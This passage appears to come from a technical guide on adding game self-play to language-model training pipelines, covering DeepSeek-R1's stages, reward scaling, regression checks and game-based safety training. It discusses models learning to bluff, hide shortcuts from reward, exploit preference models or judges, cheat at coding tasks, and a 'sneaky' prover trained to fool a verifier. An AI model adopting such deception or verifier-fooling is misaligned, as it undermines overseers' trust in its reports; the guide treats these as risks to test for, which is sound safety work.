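3. **Measure bluffing directly.** Give the model a jack after the opponent has passed, at least 300 times, and record how often it bets. At a true rate of one in three, 300 trials give a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. A rate near one third is correct play, not a fault, but it shows whether the model has learned a deceptive strategy that could carry over.
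4. **Change the setting and keep the incentive.** Let the model know about a fault in a used laptop. In one version it plays a game whose rules allow lying about the fault. In another it is selling the laptop to a customer who asks about faults, and in a third it advises a friend who is thinking of buying it. More lying in the game alone is a change in play. More lying to the customer or the friend is a warning that the strategy has spread. To detect a rise from 2% to 5%, use about 600 conversations per setting from each version of the model.
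5. **Compare the model's account with the record.** After a game or task, ask what it did and why, then check the answer against the log. Keep the results out of the reward, because penalizing admissions could teach the model to hide its shortcuts.
6. **Test the whole product.** If an agent keeps notes or revises its own instructions, repeat the honesty tests after it has competed for several rounds. A test of the model alone would miss the kind of change that Ying and colleagues found. Include the tests for flattery and refusals too, since game training can weaken behavior that earlier training established.

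If the results change between the two sets of tests, training one copy of the model on tic-tac-toe and another on Kuhn poker, with the same number of updates, can help identify the cause. If both copies become less honest, the likely cause is something they share, such as the competitive reward or drift away from the original model. If only the poker copy does, bluffing is the more likely cause. Several training runs on each game would show whether the difference between the copies is larger than expected by chance.

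## Using both rewards in one training pipeline

Developers of general-purpose assistants can usually combine rewards, using fixed checks where possible and human preferences elsewhere. They must then decide how to order, mix and weight the two. The best-documented pipelines combine preferences with rewards for mathematics, code and puzzles, but not with self-play on games, so a team that wants to add games has to reason partly by analogy with those pipelines.

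### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

*DeepSeek-R1* gives benchmark scores for R1-Zero, which learned only from rule-computed rewards, and for every later checkpoint. DeepSeek built the finished model in four stages:

1. It collected reasoning traces from R1-Zero that reached right answers, had annotators and a language model rewrite them in a natural style and a single language, and fine-tuned the base model on thousands of them.
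2. It trained the result by reinforcement learning on fixed checks, with an extra reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language.
3. It sampled about 600,000 correct solutions, mostly to mathematics and coding problems, added about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning with both kinds of reward.

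| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Rewritten traces | Fixed checks | Second fine-tuning | Both rewards (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

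The rewritten traces made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Training on fixed checks recovered 15 of those points. The GPQA-Diamond score also fell, and although it rose at every later stage, the finished model is still 4.3 points below R1-Zero. Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints would miss this gap. The preference reward can't have caused the GPQA-Diamond loss, which appeared three stages before that reward was introduced.

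The language reward reduced performance less. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, traces drifted into mixed languages unless the reward was used. With the reward, mathematics scores hardly changed and coding scores fell slightly. Consistent language is only part of what makes a trace readable.

DeepSeek writes the reward for the last stage as a sum:

$$R=R_{\text{reasoning}}+R_{\text{general}}+R_{\text{language}}$$

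Each prompt belongs to one kind of data, so only one of the first two terms seems to apply to it. A mathematics problem gets a reward computed by rules, and a general request gets a score from either the helpfulness model or the safety model. The helpfulness model evaluates only the final answer, as does the reward model used by Bhaskar and colleagues, while the safety model also evaluates the trace.

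This stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points and the AIME score by less than 2. The score on ArenaHard, another chat test, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Part of that gain may come from fitting the test, because DeepSeek had labelled the reward model's training pairs using ArenaHard's judging prompt. DeepSeek calls the gains in code and mathematics marginal, although the Codeforces rating rose by 283. DeepSeek also shows a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while Codeforces results fell.

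DeepSeek's rule-checked data included 15,000 logic problems, among them ciphers and Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues. The problems have known answers and no opponent.

### Three later orders

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a current Amazon pipeline for a 106-billion-parameter model. Puzzles make up 16.7% of the prompts in the pipeline's reasoning stage. They come from 134 programs, some of them from Reasoning Gym, and the model answers each puzzle in a single reply, so this isn't self-play either. Because the model trains on Reasoning Gym puzzles, Reasoning Gym can no longer serve as an independent test of transfer for it.

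Two pipelines from Nvidia, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), put preferences elsewhere:

| Pipeline | Order of stages after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | **Preferences**, instructions, mathematics, code, software engineering |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Instructions, several subjects and tool use, distillation, **preferences**, long documents, code, software engineering |
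| Chang and colleagues | Reasoning, code, instructions, three kinds of tool use, **preferences** |

Chang and colleagues put preference training last so that the policy has less time to exploit the preference reward, which is the easiest to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* puts it first because it makes answers less wordy and repetitive, so more useful reasoning fits within a limit such as 64,000 tokens. Chang and colleagues instead control length by penalising answers that are longer than the shortest correct one in their group, which may be why they can leave preference training until the end.

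The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) argues that DeepSeek could introduce preference rewards only after earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. The first Nvidia pipeline shows that this does not hold for every pipeline. Chang and colleagues claim only that their own order worked, not that it is the best.

Some teams run no preference stage of their own. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that work on verifiable rewards often goes straight from an instruction-tuned model to reinforcement learning. Most such models have already had preference training, so the preference stage still comes first, but someone else has run it.

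### Where games would fit

Game results don't reward tact, refusals or honesty, so training on games can weaken them. The reason to train on games first is that a later preference stage can restore some of what was lost. The improvement may be superficial, as it was in Anthropic's experiments on cheating at coding tasks, where RLHF improved the model's behavior mainly in chat. A team that follows this order should therefore test for cheating both before and after the preference stage.

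Putting game training last makes its effect easy to measure, because no later training obscures it. However, users then get a model whose most recent training did not score its manners or refusals. On balance, games seem to belong with the other fixed checks, before a short preference stage, but nobody has compared the two orders directly.

A team can also mix both kinds of prompt in each batch, so the policy keeps training on one skill while it learns another, much as Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into their updates. But a tic-tac-toe game with seven replies of 1,700 tokens each has about 12,000 tokens, compared with perhaps 400 for a chat answer. If the update adds up the contributions of all tokens, as SPIRAL's does, a batch with equal numbers of games and chats is about 97% game text, so it is safer to set the shares by tokens than by number of prompts.

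A third option is to distill several specialist models into one. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* includes a stage of on-policy distillation, in which the policy writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists give to each token. This stage is meant to combine the specialists' skills and limit the loss of skills from earlier stages.

### Adding two rewards on different scales

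Suppose a policy plays a game and explains its moves, and the developer adds the game result to a preference score for the explanation. On three public sets of human comparisons, Chang and colleagues found average gaps of 4.2 to 6.7 points between the reward model's scores for chosen and rejected answers. A win and a loss differ by only 2. Four games from the same starting position might give these rewards:

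| Game | Result | Preference score | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage after normalising each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 6 | 7 | −3 | −0.26 |
| B | +1 | 12 | 13 | +3 | +1.63 |
| C | −1 | 14 | 13 | +3 | +0.26 |
| D | −1 | 8 | 7 | −3 | −1.63 |

With the plain sum, the preference score dominates. A loss with an excellent explanation (C) gets the same advantage as a win with a good one (B), and the policy learns to avoid a win with a poor explanation (A). GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it rescales the total only after the two rewards have been added.

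The last column normalises each reward before adding them. The results already have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The preference scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16, so game B's score becomes $(12-10)/3.16=0.63$ and its total is 1.63. Game B now gets about six times the advantage of game C. Game A's advantage is still slightly negative because the two rewards have equal weight. Doubling the weight of the result would raise A to +0.74 and lower C to −0.74, so every win would have a positive advantage.

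Normalising within each group can amplify noise. If the four preference scores were 9.8, 10.1, 10.2 and 9.9, the differences would probably be noise, but dividing by their standard deviation would still give exactly the same last column. Chang and colleagues met this problem when they used a language model to grade web searches. In a group of 16, a lone success got an advantage of +3.75 whether it beat the others by 1.0 or by 0.1. They stopped dividing by the standard deviation, and the new run scored higher at every matched test. When two rewards are summed, it is better to divide each one by its typical spread over many prompts. With a fixed divisor of 3.16, the near-identical scores would change the advantages by at most 0.06.

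DeepSeek's switch avoids adding an outcome reward to a preference score, but the relative scale of the two can still matter. If the algorithm subtracts only the mean reward, a chat prompt whose scores vary by 4 points either way moves the policy about four times as far per token as a game scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts preferences on the same scale as a game result. The policy writes several answers, the program picks one at random as a reference, and a judge model compares the others with it. An answer gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't. Training was steadier than with an ordinary reward model, which had encouraged answers that ended by explaining at length how well they met the request. The paper presents these rewards as verifiable, but they still come from human preferences, because the judge learned from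 human preference data.

### Finding out whether one stage has undone another

Every training stage changes the same parameters, so a later stage can damage earlier gains regardless of the order. Chang and colleagues saw this in trial runs of their preference stage. Unfiltered prompts from one dataset made coding and instruction following worse, and with another dataset, scientific reasoning declined while the reward slowly rose. In the run they kept, the chat scores rose by 6 and 14 points, and scores on the other tests they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

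Training on verifiable rewards can also harm a model's performance, though it is easy to mistake evaluation noise for harm. Chang and colleagues report GPQA-Diamond scores of 73.5 after the reasoning stage and 67.9 after the coding stage. The next checkpoint scored 71.1 in one evaluation and 73.4 in another. On AIME 2025, repeated tests of a single checkpoint differed by 4.6 points.

A more sensitive method compares answers question by question. If $b$ questions went from right to wrong and $c$ went from wrong to right, with one attempt at each, the change is probably real when

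$$|b-c|>2\sqrt{b+c}$$

Suppose a model misses 40 questions it used to get right and gets 20 right that it used to miss, on a test of 500. The net loss is 20 questions, or 4 percentage points, and the threshold is about 15.5, so the loss is probably real. With 20 such tests, about one per checkpoint will cross the threshold by chance, so the test is worth repeating before anyone changes the training.

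The team should use the same tests throughout training and compare each checkpoint's score with the best earlier score as well as the previous one, since DeepSeek's loss on GPQA-Diamond is visible only in comparison with the best earlier score. If a loss appears after a mixed stage, the team can repeat the stage without the preference reward to see which reward caused it.

### Turning preference learning into a game

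Nash learning from human feedback treats preference learning itself as a two-player game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and the winner is the one whose answer people would prefer, as predicted by a model of their choices. Training looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

The motive for treating preferences as a game is that they can be cyclic, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, and a single score per answer cannot represent a cycle. Suppose people prefer a detailed answer to a short one 90% of the time, the short one to a cautious one 60% of the time, and the cautious one to the detailed one 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives the detailed answer the highest score, since it wins 65% of its comparisons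 overall. A policy trained hard on that score would always write the detailed answer, which loses to the cautious one 60% of the time. The solution to the game is to write the cautious answer two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time, which wins half the comparisons against each of the three answers.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduces Nash-MD, a training method in which the policy competes against a blend of itself and its starting version. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, judged by a large language model, the best version of Nash-MD beat a policy trained by ordinary RLHF. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in plain self-play on preferences, proposes a modified method, and proves that its final policy converges.

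*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interprets the solution as an aligned policy because no competitor can exploit it. This interpretation is too generous if people prefer flattery, because a flattering policy would then win the game. The method represents people's choices more faithfully, but it can't correct preferences like this one.

### Attackers, defenders and checkers

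In safety training, a game can supply difficult cases that a fixed dataset lacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has one model alternate between writing prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and responding to those prompts safely. A separate language model determines which role won. The attacks were 21.8% more diverse than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The defender was more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker, with a reported improvement of 65.5% on the WildJailbreak benchmark. Giving both roles private reasoning traces made the attacks even more diverse and reduced refusals of harmless requests.

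This agrees with the evidence from small games that a model learns less from a fixed opponent than from one that improves. The paper also proves that a defender at the game's equilibrium would respond safely to any attack, but the judge determines what counts as safe. An attacker can win by exploiting the judge's mistakes as well as the defender's, so people should read a sample of the successful attacks.

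*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) based rewards on both a known answer and a judge's assessment. The judge, a small model called the verifier, learned to predict whether solutions to grade-school mathematics problems were correct. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted.

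During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky prover's. Rewarding correct answers alone had made solutions harder to check. Both provers were trained to convince the same verifier, so the known answer separated clear explanation from skilled deception. A similar reward could apply to explanations of game moves, with a game engine supplying the facts, but this is untested.

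### Decisions for a team considering games

1. Decide whether games are worth trying before cheaper methods. Li and colleagues got most of their gain from distillation, so if a stronger teacher is available, distil first and measure what is left to gain.
2. Fix the tests and the starting checkpoint. Run the whole set twice on that checkpoint to learn how much scores vary by chance. Include refusals, flattery and honesty, and keep any puzzle generator used in training out of the transfer tests.
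3. Choose the games. Check their programs, then let the untrained policy play a few hundred rounds. Drop or simplify a game that it rarely finishes or that always ends the same way.
4. Run a small pilot with three random seeds. Compare it with mathematics training on the same number of tokens and with a run in which a coin toss decides the winner. Stop if the real results don't beat the coin toss on tasks outside the games.
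5. Choose the order. Try games before and after preference training on a small model, and compare the two finished models, since a gain halfway through may not last.
6. Choose how to combine the rewards. Giving each prompt one kind of reward is the simplest. If the rewards have to be added, log how much each one contributes to the advantage, and check that wins usually get a higher advantage than losses.
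7. Decide when to stop the preference stage. Collect fresh human judgements at intervals, and stop when they no longer improve or when the question-by-question comparison shows a real loss elsewhere.
8. Decide whether to keep the games. Train a second model through the same pipeline without them, and spend the saved computing time on more mathematics or code. Keep the games only if the finished model with them reasons better and does no worse on the honesty and safety tests.
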